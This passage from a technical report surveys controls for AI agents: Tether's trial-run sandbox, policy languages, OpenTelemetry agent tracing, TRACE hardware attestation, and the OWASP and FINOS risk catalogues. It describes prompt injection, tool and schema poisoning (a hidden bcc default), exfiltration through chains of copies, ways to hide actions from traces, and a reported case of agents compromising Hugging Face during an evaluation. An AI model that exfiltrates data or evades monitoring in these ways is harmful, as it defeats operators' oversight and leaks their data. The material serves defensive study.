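ActPlane checks operations as they happen, whereas *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on trial first. The command works on a disposable layer over the real files, while a local proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether, which comes largely from Google DeepMind and Google, records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

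In the paper's main example, a company lets an agent upload a status report but wants to keep an inventory file private. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the identical upload command again. A rule that looks only at the command would give the same answer both times. Tether keeps a label σ for each file and updates it with every action. In simplified form:

copy(*a*, *b*): σ(*b*) becomes σ(*a*) ⊔ loc(*b*)

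upload(*b*): allow only if σ(*b*) ⊑ Public

Here loc(*b*) is the label of the folder that holds *b*, ⊔ takes the stricter of two labels, and ⊑ means "no stricter than". After the copy, the report has the inventory's "Sensitive" label, so the second upload fails. The label would also persist through a longer chain of copies.

Tether also lets people check a policy before using it. The rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Sistla and colleagues proved that no sequence of actions permitted under their policy could bring secret data into the agent's context. The proof covers the eleven abstract actions but doesn't guarantee that Tether translates every system call correctly, so the team tested the translation with generated programs and an attacking agent. The attacking agent's success rate on ten small tasks fell from 40% to zero over three rounds of repairs.

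On recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of ordinary runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of ordinary runs.

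The perfect score covers only the 344 attacks whose every step Tether could trace and had a model for. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need a person or a language model to judge content. No rule about files and connections can detect a malicious edit to a file that the agent is supposed to edit. The researchers also refined their policy using runs from the benchmarks, so new tasks could well produce more mistakes.

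Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one task in a thousand were an attack and Tether caught it, the company would also get about 46 alarms from the other 999 tasks. Some would be worth checking, since 50 of the 74 false alarms in the experiment came from unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 involved commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files along with the rest. Tether cannot tell whether the agent ran such a command to get the secret files' contents.

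### Rules for a shell and for typed tools

These rules are much harder to write for some tools than for others. A typed tool, such as a copying tool that takes a source and a destination, has a fixed purpose and named arguments. A general shell tool takes a line of text that can do almost anything.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the inventory rule in Dogwood, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about sequences of actions. With typed tools, the rule can check whether the agent earlier copied from the inventory to the file it now wants to upload. With a shell tool, Dogwood has only the text of earlier commands, so the rule has to match the exact command that made the copy and misses a different command with the same effect.

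Typed tools don't make the problem disappear. Dogwood keeps a log of events but no label for each file, so every additional copy in a chain needs another pattern. If *m* different actions can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. With three such actions and chains of up to three copies, that is 39, and a chain of four would still get through. A broad rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent opened the inventory, but it would block harmless reports as well. Strands Box, Amazon's sandbox for Dogwood, narrows the gap by recording which files a command reads and writes, though only for commands that its own shell implements.

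A company can avoid much of this work by not giving the office agent a shell. An agent that only reads documents and sends email can do its job with a few typed tools, and a gateway can then check each call with a short rule. But developers want coding agents to run arbitrary programs, so the rules for these agents have to work at the level of the operating system and will probably take a long time to get right. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an older access-control system for Linux, took about five years.

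### Does this layer need its own standard?

Much of what these controls use is already standard. For example, Solo.io created the open-source project agentgateway and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2025, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 4 June 2026 (agentgateway, 2026). Sun (2025), in *Solo.io Contributes agentgateway to Linux Foundation*, argued that most existing gateways predate AI agents and would need major rebuilding to support agent protocols.

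Yet the features described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* are largely familiar. The gateway checks identities with signed tokens and with certificates at both ends of a connection. It can send requests to an outside service for authorisation, and it follows the Gateway API, an existing format for configuring gateways on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Its support for MCP and for Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, is newer. Because MCP's July release put tool names in web headers, even a gateway that can't read MCP messages can do some of this work.

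The case for a new sandbox standard is more about convenience than security. Alibaba created OpenSandbox and contributed it to the foundation in October 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). It offers one set of commands to create, pause and delete a sandbox, and another to run programs and handle files inside it. The same commands work whether Docker or Kubernetes provides the isolation. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) concedes that sandboxing is not new, but argues that agents now request sandboxes while a task is running and that every provider has a different interface for this.

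Developers will benefit from that, since they can change providers without rewriting the agent. But two providers could support the same command for creating a sandbox and still isolate programs to different degrees. If the agent can choose the sandbox's configuration, the company also has to make sure it can't get unrestricted network access just by requesting it. OpenSandbox's server validates each request before creating anything, and that check would be a sensible place to enforce such a limit.

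Existing operating-system and network standards are therefore enough to stop an action. They are weaker at explaining a refusal, and ActPlane's results suggest that explanations help agents finish their work. A standard way to return a reason with the error would be a small addition, useful to any framework. A common vocabulary for actions would also help. Sistla and colleagues had to express their inventory example separately for NVIDIA's OpenShell, Cedar, Dogwood and Tether, and the first two could not distinguish the harmless upload from the harmful one. With shared definitions of "copy" and "upload", a company could move a rule about contracts from one monitor to another, though it would still have to specify for each one which files are contracts.

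## OpenTelemetry and shared records of what agents did

Software companies have already agreed on an open standard for recording what programs do, called OpenTelemetry. It gives developers a shared vocabulary for describing a program's work and lets them send those records to whatever tool their company uses to store and search them. MCP's maintainers now recommend it in place of the protocol's own logging. Its history is the closest precedent for moving agent controls out of individual frameworks, although a company can recover much more easily from a faulty record of an email than from a control that wrongly lets an agent send one.

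### How two rival projects became one standard

Monitoring vendors used to write their own libraries for collecting data from customers' programs, each with its own format. According to OpenTelemetry, a company that wanted to change vendors had to replace the libraries in its code. Two projects tried to fix this. OpenTracing belonged to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts shared infrastructure software, and OpenCensus came from Google. The projects overlapped, so developers who wanted to avoid committing to a vendor still had to choose between two standards.

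OpenTracing and OpenCensus merged to form OpenTelemetry in May 2019. The maintainers archived OpenTracing in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023, so users had years to move. OpenTelemetry reached graduated status, the CNCF's highest level of maturity, on 21 May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports over 12,000 contributors from more than 2,800 companies, and 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript interface in twelve months.

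Much of this success comes from how OpenTelemetry separates the interface that library authors call from the software that handles the calls. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives a short program that records calls to a model. The program needs only the interface package, so it works with whatever collection software the company already runs. If the company runs none, the recording calls do nothing. A library author can therefore add OpenTelemetry without forcing a vendor on users. Semantic conventions standardize the names used in the records, so a web request, for example, looks the same whichever library or language recorded it (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

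Vendors also still had services to sell, because OpenTelemetry generates and moves the data while cloud and monitoring companies provide the storage, alerts and analysis (Virtualization Review, *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability*, 2026). Michele Mancioppi, an OpenTelemetry maintainer at the monitoring company Dash0, said in the CNCF announcement that vendors used to compete on the quality of their telemetry and now compete on what they do with data everybody has.

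The neutral host can't have been enough by itself, because OpenTracing had the same host and still had a rival. It probably helped more with the merger, since Google and the monitoring companies could join without any of them owning the result. The two agent specifications abbreviated ACS are now roughly where OpenTracing and OpenCensus were before they merged in 2019. Their backers could merge them too, but OpenTelemetry took seven years to get from merger to graduation.

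### One email as a trace

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, the record of one operation with its start, its end and a set of named attributes. Each span also holds the identifier of the operation that started it, and linked spans form a trace. Older conventions covered web requests, calls between services and database queries, but they had nothing for running an agent, as Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) points out. A newer set, the GenAI conventions, fills that gap. Under these, the office agent's email to Maria could produce a trace like this:

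```
invoke_agent office-agent         11.2 s
├─ chat example-model              2.1 s   finish: tool_calls
├─ execute_tool read_file          0.1 s
├─ chat example-model              5.3 s   finish: tool_calls
├─ execute_tool send_email         0.9 s
└─ chat example-model              2.7 s   finish: stop
```

The top span covers the whole run. Each `chat` span below it records one call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span records one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from the coding assistant VS Code Copilot with the same structure. The main attributes in the table come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

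| Span | Recorded without special settings | Recorded only if somebody switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` |
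| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `error.type` if the call failed | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

An operator can see from this trace that the slowest step was the second model call, not the mail server, and that the agent read a file before it sent anything. However, the only attribute the conventions always require on a tool span is the type of operation. The tool's name is recommended but not required, so a framework could comply and still record only that the agent ran some tool.

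Several large products already export such data. VS Code Copilot exports traces, metrics and events, while OpenAI's Codex exports logs and metrics. Claude Code also exports logs and metrics, with traces in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform, including its managed agents, in October 2026.

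Some frameworks have recording built in and others depend on outside tools, as OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes. For each framework without it, developers have to find suitable extension points, translate the framework's operations into the shared names, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. This is much like writing policy adapters. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says the work takes substantial engineering time, and reports tests in which a team of AI agents does much of it. A tool called Weaver checks the output against the conventions, and engineers review the code.

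### The missing recipient

If the agent sent the contract to `sales@supplier.example` instead, the trace under the default settings would look the same apart from timings, token counts and identifiers. It would record that `send_email` ran without an error, but not who received the message, because the recipient is one of the tool's arguments, which those settings leave out. This falls short of the NSA's advice to log exact parameters.

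OpenTelemetry leaves content out for sensible reasons. Prompts and results are often large and sensitive, storing them costs money, and privacy law may restrict who can hold them. Someone investigating a slow mail server also usually shouldn't be able to read a draft contract. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than its database.

A company can change the default with the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, which starts at `NO_CONTENT`. Other values put the content on spans, in separate event records, or in both. OpenTelemetry suggests recording content on spans mainly before a system goes into production. For production, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access rules and putting a reference on the span. But the April 2026 text of the conventions still contained a note to "document a common approach"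 for such references, so an investigator with traces from two frameworks might have to find the missing text differently for each.

The company has to decide before an incident whether to record arguments, since nobody can recover them later if the system did not record them. For the email rule, instead of storing everything, developers could add a custom attribute containing only the recipient's domain. That would be enough to find every outside email without storing any of the contract's text. However, they would have to add the attribute in each framework, and a search for it would not work on another company's agents.

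Neither the agent span nor the tool span has a standard attribute for a policy's decision or for the person who approved a call. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which version of an agent failed. An auditor wants to know who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether the limits held.

### Names that can still change

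Almost all the evidence indicates that OpenTelemetry did not stabilise its GenAI conventions in June 2026, although Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that it had done so that month. Shah may have mistaken a change of repository for a stable release. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions moved all the GenAI definitions to a dedicated repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* explains that the old definitions are labelled deprecated only because they have moved, and that the new repository labels the conventions "Development". Holloran found everything in it still marked that way on 4 December 2026.

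Although OpenTelemetry has graduated and its traces, metrics and logs are ready for general use, the names that describe an agent's work are not settled. The April text uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` for tokens that the provider stores for reuse, while Holloran's December code uses `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A chart that searches for the first name will miss every program that uses the second, probably without an error message. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists silent failures among the reasons to care about the conventions.

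The transition rules can add to the confusion. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose software uses version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep that version as the default and offer the latest one as an option, which protects existing charts. But Datadog's *OTel Instrumentation* requires version 1.37 or later, or OpenInference, a rival set of conventions. A library can therefore follow OpenTelemetry's advice and still produce data that doesn't meet Datadog's requirement.

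Records can use the same OpenTelemetry attribute for token counts that were calculated differently. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of which the provider reads from its cache. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of prompt tokens and reports 10,000, while Anthropic reports 1,000 as `input_tokens` and lists the other 9,000 separately. The OpenTelemetry attribute is supposed to hold the total. If a developer copies each provider's number into it, the Anthropic call appears to use a tenth as much input as an identical OpenAI call. Holloran's remedy is to add up the parts before recording them, which takes a few lines of code, but developers have to notice the problem first.

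### Gaps in the record

A trace, like any other log, comes too late to stop an email, because the instrumentation closes a span only when the operation has ended. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps one trace in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of having no trace of a particular leaked email, and a 73% chance of having no trace of any of three leaks in separate runs. OpenTelemetry's design partly allows for this, because the optional code that sends content to separate storage should run whether or not the sampler keeps the trace.

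The conventions let that same code modify spans and messages, and they direct the instrumentation to save the modified values. A company would use this to remove phone numbers from its traces, but an administrator could also use it to hide an outside recipient. Somebody could also switch off the exporter or delete the stored data. OpenTelemetry was built for operators who want accurate information about their own systems, and it works well for them, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe an operator who has something to hide.

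Traces can also have gaps depending on how an agent carries out an action. Developers are expected to add OpenTelemetry spans by hand for any tools that the automatic instrumentation does not cover, and some will forget. If the agent sends mail through a shell script, the trace may contain a span for the shell tool but not the command it ran. With the malicious postmark-mcp package, the client would have correctly recorded a successful call to `send_email` but not the blind copy.

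### Signed evidence from hardware

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is meant for readers who don't want to rely on the operator's word. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

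An attestation is signed evidence, often from hardware, of what software ran and with which settings. A TRACE record uses one signature to cover the environment the agent ran in, the software, the policies that applied, the classification of the data, and the tools the agent used. If someone later changes the policy named in the record, the signature no longer matches.

The design combines existing internet standards, as Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, explains. One standard, EAT, supplies the format for the claims. Another, RATS, divides the work among an attester, a verifier and a relying party. For the office agent, the process would go roughly like this:

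1. The company runs the agent in a protected virtual machine. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization encrypts the machine's memory, so the cloud provider's administrators cannot read it.
2. The attester, which is this protected environment, produces evidence of what it is running. The signature depends on a key in the processor, not on one that the company's administrators control.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the evidence with the software and settings it expects.
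4. The relying party, such as an auditor or a customer, decides whether to accept the result.

TRACE also uses SCITT, a draft standard, to anchor records in a ledger, which makes it harder to replace an old record without anyone noticing. Anyone relying on the records still has to trust the chip maker and the verifier, but no longer has to trust the administrator, who could have edited an ordinary trace.

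PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* says a record proves that an agent ran under a specific policy, in verified hardware, on classified data and with identified tools. This claim is stronger than anything in an OpenTelemetry trace, but it covers which policy was in force, not whether the policy was any good. Microsoft's tutorial rule blocks one domain and allows all others. An agent could email the contract to a supplier under that rule and have a genuine record of doing so.

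The company could also leave actions out of the record, because a signature makes it possible to detect a changed record but not a missing one. For example, it could send unrecorded mail by running a second copy of the agent on an ordinary machine with the same mail password. To rule that out, someone has to require the records. The mail service could refuse any message from an agent that arrives without a valid one. TRACE would then be part of a safety control, and a fault in the verifier would hold up the mail.

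OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force while an agent ran. It cites an incident in which OpenAI agents compromised infrastructure at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The argument is sound, although a signed record would have helped investigators after the attack more than it would have helped Hugging Face during it. TRACE is also very new, and version 0.1 is a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. Its reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this doesn't show how widely it is used, because automated systems can download a package many times and not every download leads to a deployment.

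### From records to decisions

A shared standard for enforcement could copy much of OpenTelemetry's approach. Frameworks would call a common interface at each hook, conventions would set the names used in the request and the verdict, and companies would choose their own policy engine, as they now choose a monitoring product. Vendors could then compete on the rules and analysis behind the verdict. This would suit a company that sells threat detection, but it would suit a cloud company less if, as Montenegro argues, control over permissions helps keep customers on its platform.

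A program sends off a telemetry span and carries on without waiting for a reply. But an agent that asks for a verdict has to wait for one and then obey it, so the same faults have worse effects.

| Fault | Effect on the trace | Effect on a check before each email |
|---|---|---|
| The framework does not call the shared code | One operation is missing | The email goes out unchecked |
| The receiving service is down | Some data is lost and the agent keeps working | The agent stops sending mail, or sends it unchecked |
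| Two programs use different names for the recipient | A search misses some emails | The rule finds no recipient, so its default decides |
| Two providers count tokens differently | A cost chart is wrong until somebody recalculates it | A spending cap stops one agent too early or another too late |

OpenTelemetry spread partly because its interface does nothing until someone installs the software that implements it. A safety control with that default would be dangerous. Microsoft's toolkit had a similar default, allowing every action when a developer had loaded no policy files. A shared enforcement interface would need to refuse actions by default. That gives library authors a good reason not to add it, because their users' programs could stop working after an update.

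Gradual adoption is also riskier for a shared policy format than for OpenTelemetry. A company that gets traces from four of its five frameworks can see most of what its agents did and add the fifth later, but if only four enforce the email rule, an attacker can target the fifth. OpenTelemetry could tolerate years of changing names because analysts can usually correct old data. A company can't take back an email sent to the wrong person, so a policy format would need settled names, and tests of each framework's adapter, before companies relied on it.

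OpenTelemetry's vocabulary is the safest part to adopt now. Microsoft's specification and competing ones could use its names for agents, conversations and tools in the facts a policy engine receives. Investigators could then match each verdict to the span for the same call without a translation table. The policy engine should still get those facts directly from the host, because a trace can arrive late or not at all. If the office agent's rule depended on finding the `read_file` span in a sampled store, it would miss the contract nine times out of ten.

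## OWASP and FINOS: shared lists of risks and controls

OpenTelemetry gives companies common names for what an agent did, and a control catalogue adds common names for what can go wrong and for the measures against it. A buyer can then ask vendors how they deal with "tool poisoning" without first explaining the term, and an auditor can compare their answers entry by entry. But adopting every list in this section would not by itself stop a company's office agent from emailing the draft contract to a supplier. Somebody still has to write a rule against it and put that rule where the agent can't avoid it.

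Catalogues also differ from vulnerability databases in that they describe classes of failure rather than individual bugs. Microsoft cites two bugs in MCP software, one of which reportedly let strangers run code through MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Developers can patch a bug like that, but new software will keep producing failures of the same class.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP is best known for its Top 10 list of security flaws in web applications. It now has a Top 10 for MCP, and Microsoft has rated its Agent Governance Toolkit against all ten entries. The examples below apply these entries to the office agent.

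| OWASP entry | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|
| MCP01 Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure | The mail password ends up in a log |
| MCP02 Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep | The agent gets permission to email one supplier and keeps it for later tasks |
| MCP03 Tool Poisoning | The description of `send_email` tells the model to copy in an outsider |
| MCP04 Software Supply Chain Attacks | The company installs the malicious postmark-mcp package |
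| MCP05 Command Injection & Execution | The mail server runs a command hidden in an attachment's file name |
| MCP06 Intent Flow Subversion | A supplier's document turns the agent away from the employee's request |
| MCP07 Insufficient Authentication & Authorization | The mail server accepts calls without a valid token |
| MCP08 Lack of Audit and Telemetry | Nobody can find out who received the contract |
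| MCP09 Shadow MCP Servers | An employee connects a mail server that the security team doesn't know about |
| MCP10 Context Injection & Over-Sharing | Text from the contract reaches a tool that didn't need it |

Tool poisoning works because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. If a malicious server hides an instruction in a description, the model may follow it as if the application's developer had written it. The instruction could also steer the model away from a competing tool. A scanner can check the descriptions for such instructions before the model reads them. If the model follows one anyway and adds an outside address, the email rule refuses the call. One control can therefore partly cover several entries, and most entries need more than one.

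OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents whether or not they use MCP. Its fifth entry, Unexpected Code Execution, concerns agents that run shell commands or generated code in ways the operator did not intend. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is a nonprofit through which banks and technology companies develop shared software. Its *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* summarises OWASP's advice on this risk, which is to run code in a sandbox, keep a version-controlled list of what may run automatically, and check generated code before a separate step runs it.

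If the office agent sends the contract with a short script, this entry applies, and so does Excessive Agency, from OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models. One of OWASP's examples of Excessive Agency is an extension that is meant to run one shell command but doesn't block others. If the agent reaches its shell through MCP, the MCP list's entry on command execution may also apply. A vendor could truthfully claim that its sandbox alone addresses three OWASP risks.

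### Old threats and new ones

In its January 2026 paper on MCP, the Coalition for Secure AI instead grouped threats into twelve categories, from identity to logging, and sorted the threats in each category by how closely they relate to MCP. The paper's contributors include people from Google, Anthropic, IBM and PayPal.

| Group | Number of threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to MCP | 7 | Tool poisoning, shadow servers, overreliance on the model |
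| Known threats that MCP changes or amplifies | 8 | Prompt injection, approval fatigue, attacks that run up a company's bill |
| Conventional | 19 | Stolen credentials, command injection, unrestricted network access |

By this count, 19 of the 34 threats, or 56%, are conventional. A company probably already has the measures to deal with most of those, so it doesn't need to wait for an agent standard. The Coalition itself recommends many existing technologies, including OAuth, Open Policy Agent and OpenTelemetry. But a count of threats doesn't measure how often each one happens or how much damage it does. The Coalition also argues that older risk frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, while MCP puts a language model at the centre of security decisions.

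The paper's sorting of risks is debatable. It treats confusingly named servers as specific to MCP, but any malicious software can borrow a genuine package's name, as postmark-mcp did.

Some of the finer distinctions help testers think of attacks they might never try if they had only the heading "tool poisoning". The Coalition separates tool poisoning, in which an attacker alters a tool's description, from "full schema poisoning", which alters the structure of the tool's arguments. A poisoned schema could give `send_email` an optional `bcc` argument with an outsider's address as its default value. The Rego rule shown earlier accepts only three named arguments, so it would block the call if the client filled in the default. If the server filled it in, the rule would miss the address because it would be added after the check.

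The Coalition lists a third kind, "resource content poisoning", for instructions hidden in the data that a tool returns, such as the supplier's document. The definition contrasts it with prompt injection, which it calls threat 12, but in the paper's own numbering prompt injection is threat 11 and threat 12 is an attacker who intercepts network traffic. The number 8 also means different things in different rows of the main table. These slips are small, but people cite threats by number, so a vendor that claimed to cover "threat 12" could mean either encryption or a filter for malicious text.

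For companies that can't accept a model running a dangerous tool without confirmation, the paper suggests either locking the client's settings so that ordinary users can't turn off the confirmation prompt, or having the server request confirmation through MCP. Locking the settings is better for the office agent, because a server can't detect whether a person or a script answered its request.

### FINOS and the path from text to code

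A bank's agent can fail in the same ways as any other company's, but the bank also has to convince regulators that the agent is under control. FINOS already had a shared set of controls for cloud services, the Common Cloud Controls, which *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes as consistent across the major cloud providers. A related project extends the model to AI, so that providers can "attest once, inherit everywhere" (FINOS, 2025). For instance, a provider would show once that it encrypts stored data, and every bank could then use that evidence.

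FINOS released version 1 of its AI Governance Framework in June 2025, after nine months as a draft. In *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, Eberhardt (2025) counted 34 risks and mitigations, with mappings to seven outside references such as the EU AI Act. Banks could export the framework as JSON, a machine-readable format, to help them collect evidence automatically.

Version 2, released in November 2025, added six risks for agents, each paired with a mitigation, bringing the total to 46 (FINOS (2025)). Tetrate (2025), an AI infrastructure vendor, had announced six such pairs the month before as its own expansion of the framework. Vendors often know a lot about new risks, so their help is welcome, but a bank should check whether a control describes something the bank needs or a product the vendor sells.

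The third and current version dates from 26 October 2026 (FINOS (2026)). Published totals for version 1 alone range from 30 to 35, so a claim to cover a percentage of the framework means little without the version and counting method.

One of FINOS's agent risks, RI-24 (*Agent Action Authorization Bypass*), closely fits the email example. It describes an agent that should only answer customers' questions but gains access to a payment system and starts making transfers, perhaps because of malicious text. The entry also covers agents that combine several permitted calls to reach a forbidden result. The least-privilege framework, MI-18, is the mitigation that best matches this risk. The table follows the risk from the catalogue to the evidence.

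| Stage | For the office agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | RI-24: the agent acts beyond its authority | The company decides that the entry doesn't apply |
| Control | MI-18: check the agent's role, the tool and the arguments before each call | The company never defines which recipients are acceptable |
| Design | An architecture file attaches the control to the mail tool | The running system differs from the file |
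| Check | A policy engine refuses outside addresses | The agent sends mail by another route |
| Evidence | A log of allowed and refused calls, with the agent's identity | Calls that went around the check leave no entry |

To get from "control" to "check", a person has to turn prose into a rule. MI-18 necessarily leaves the list of acceptable recipients to the company. The evidence in the last column has to be interpreted carefully, because a log with no refusals could mean that the agent behaved perfectly or that the check never ran. The company can find out which by regularly asking the agent to email a test address outside the company and looking for the refusal.

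### How specific can a catalogue be?

Much of MI-18 is general advice, but its part on operating systems is nearly detailed enough to build from. Because an agent with a shell can bypass gateways, FINOS recommends a small broker program beneath the agent that starts every other program on the agent's behalf. It also recommends that the operating system separately enforce the list of permitted programs, and that the broker refuse to run anything if the operating system's mechanism is unavailable.

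The list of allowed programs should give each program's full path and the arguments it may take. Checking only the form of a command is too weak, since `rm -rf ./build` deletes one folder and `rm -rf /`, which has the same form, attempts to delete everything on the machine. FINOS also warns against listing interpreters such as Python, because they will run any code they receive. The search program `find` can also be dangerous, because it has an option that starts other programs. General-purpose code should run in a sandbox with no credentials and no network access by default. It should produce a proposal, such as a set of edits, that someone can review before a separate step applies it.

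Few office managers or even developers would think of every option that lets an otherwise harmless program run another one. A shared catalogue is a good way to list these options, so that each bank doesn't have to find them separately.

For high-risk operations, MI-18 suggests that several agents of different types take part in the approval. This recommendation is more doubtful, because the same hidden instruction might mislead all the agents if they use the same model and read the same supplier's document. The framework also calls for human approval above set thresholds, which is a safer check before a contract leaves the company.

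FINOS's MI-18 recommends short denial messages because a detailed refusal can help an agent that keeps retrying to find gaps in the policy. But in ActPlane's experiments, agents complied far more often when a refusal came with a reason. The FINOS advice is meant for hijacked agents, while explanations mainly help confused ones. A company could compromise by telling the agent "outside email needs approval" without revealing how the rule recognises an outside address. The FINOS catalogue has no test results, so a company can't use it to estimate what it would gain or lose by following the advice.

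### Governance as code

FINOS uses the term "governance as code" for a chain of open projects that runs from choosing a use case to producing evidence for auditors. Andrews and Cowan (2026) describe the chain in *Unifying the Industry, Unleashing the Organization*, a set of slides for a finance conference. Cowan, who works at the British bank NatWest, proposes using the AI Governance Framework for the policy and CALM to express it in machine-readable form. OpenTelemetry records what happens, and Grafana, an open-source dashboard, displays it. Other projects cover security and cost.

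CALM, the Common Architecture Language Model, describes a system's components in a structured file and attaches controls to them. A bank can approve one version of the file, then check whether the deployed software still matches it. FINOS considers this check more pressing when coding agents write the software, because the result can drift from the approved design. For the office agent, the check could reveal that a developer had added a shell tool after the security review, but not that the email rule contained a mistake.

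Fluxnova, a FINOS program for managing workflows, already provides some of the checks, including approval checkpoints, dual authorisation, kill switches and audit trails. If the office agent could send outside email only through a Fluxnova workflow, the workflow could hold the contract until two managers approved it. If the agent also had its own mail password, it could bypass the workflow, so the bank would still need the network and credential controls described earlier.

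Cowan says the layer joining these projects is still missing. FINOS likewise says it is building the pipeline, though it offers a demonstration in which an agent handles loan approvals. A bank can therefore use the parts today, but it has to connect them itself, and those connections determine whether a control in the catalogue becomes a working check.

In June 2026 FINOS also launched an MCP server for its framework. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) presents it as a way to enforce strict compliance where models connect to other systems. This seems too strong, because an MCP server governs only its own tools. An agent could look up a rule through this server and then break it using another server's tools.

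### What financial companies want

Carter and Ellison's September 2026 study for the Linux Foundation and FINOS reports on a half-day summit in London on 24 June, attended by about 50 invited technology executives. It records the views of the executives and speakers, who also supplied its figures. Most of the figures concern software flaws rather than agents. Speakers said the industry had 18 to 24 months to patch its systems before automated attacks could exploit the flaws, and that between two-thirds and three-quarters of AI-written patches were good enough to use.

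The study's most relevant finding for agents is that the industry had no common standard for discovering other agents, managing long-running tasks, proving on whose behalf an agent acts, or narrowing an agent's access when a person delegates a job to it. A catalogue can list these problems, but solving them will take protocols and software. The study urges banks to join the groups that write those protocols.

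In a separate survey, 52% of respondents named security and privacy as the primary barrier to putting AI into production, according to Linux Foundation's *The 2026 State of Open Source in Financial Services* (2026). FINOS's *The State of Open Source in Financial Services* (2026) reports that 47% thought collaboration delivered the most value in industry standards, and governance was a bigger obstacle than technology to wider use of agents.

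These answers show demand for shared work, at least among people who already favour it, since 88% of respondents considered open source valuable to their organisation's future. They don't show that shared controls prevent more incidents. The average savings of $4.1 million a year reported in the Linux Foundation's *Innovation at Speed* (2026) don't show this either, because they cover open-source software in general.

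### What a mapping proves

Vendors often publish a mapping, a table that matches their features to the entries in a catalogue. Microsoft says its toolkit fully covers seven of the ten OWASP risks for MCP. It rates its coverage of the other three (secret exposure, intent flow subversion and shadow servers) as partial, and lists what it plans to add for each. Acknowledging these gaps is more candid than claiming full coverage, but Microsoft is still rating its own product. "Fully covers" means that a relevant feature exists, and the rating doesn't show how often that feature works.

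To estimate protection, a buyer would need two numbers for each risk *i*: its share of all attacks, *wᵢ*, and the fraction of those attacks that the product stops, *cᵢ*. The overall fraction stopped is then

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*c*₁₀

Suppose, for illustration, that the toolkit stops 90% of attacks in the seven fully covered categories and 30% in the other three. If those three make up 10% of all attacks, the toolkit stops 84% overall. If they make up 60%, it stops 54%, even though the mapping is the same. The 60% share is quite possible for an office agent that reads documents from outsiders, because hidden instructions that redirect an agent mid-task count as intent flow subversion, one of the three categories.

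A toolkit can also be listed as covering a category but miss some attacks within it. Microsoft counts supply chain attacks as fully covered, and it describes features that scan tool descriptions, check calls and inspect responses. But the malicious postmark-mcp server added its blind copy after any checks on the call. If the server returned an ordinary result, the toolkit would probably have let the contract through.

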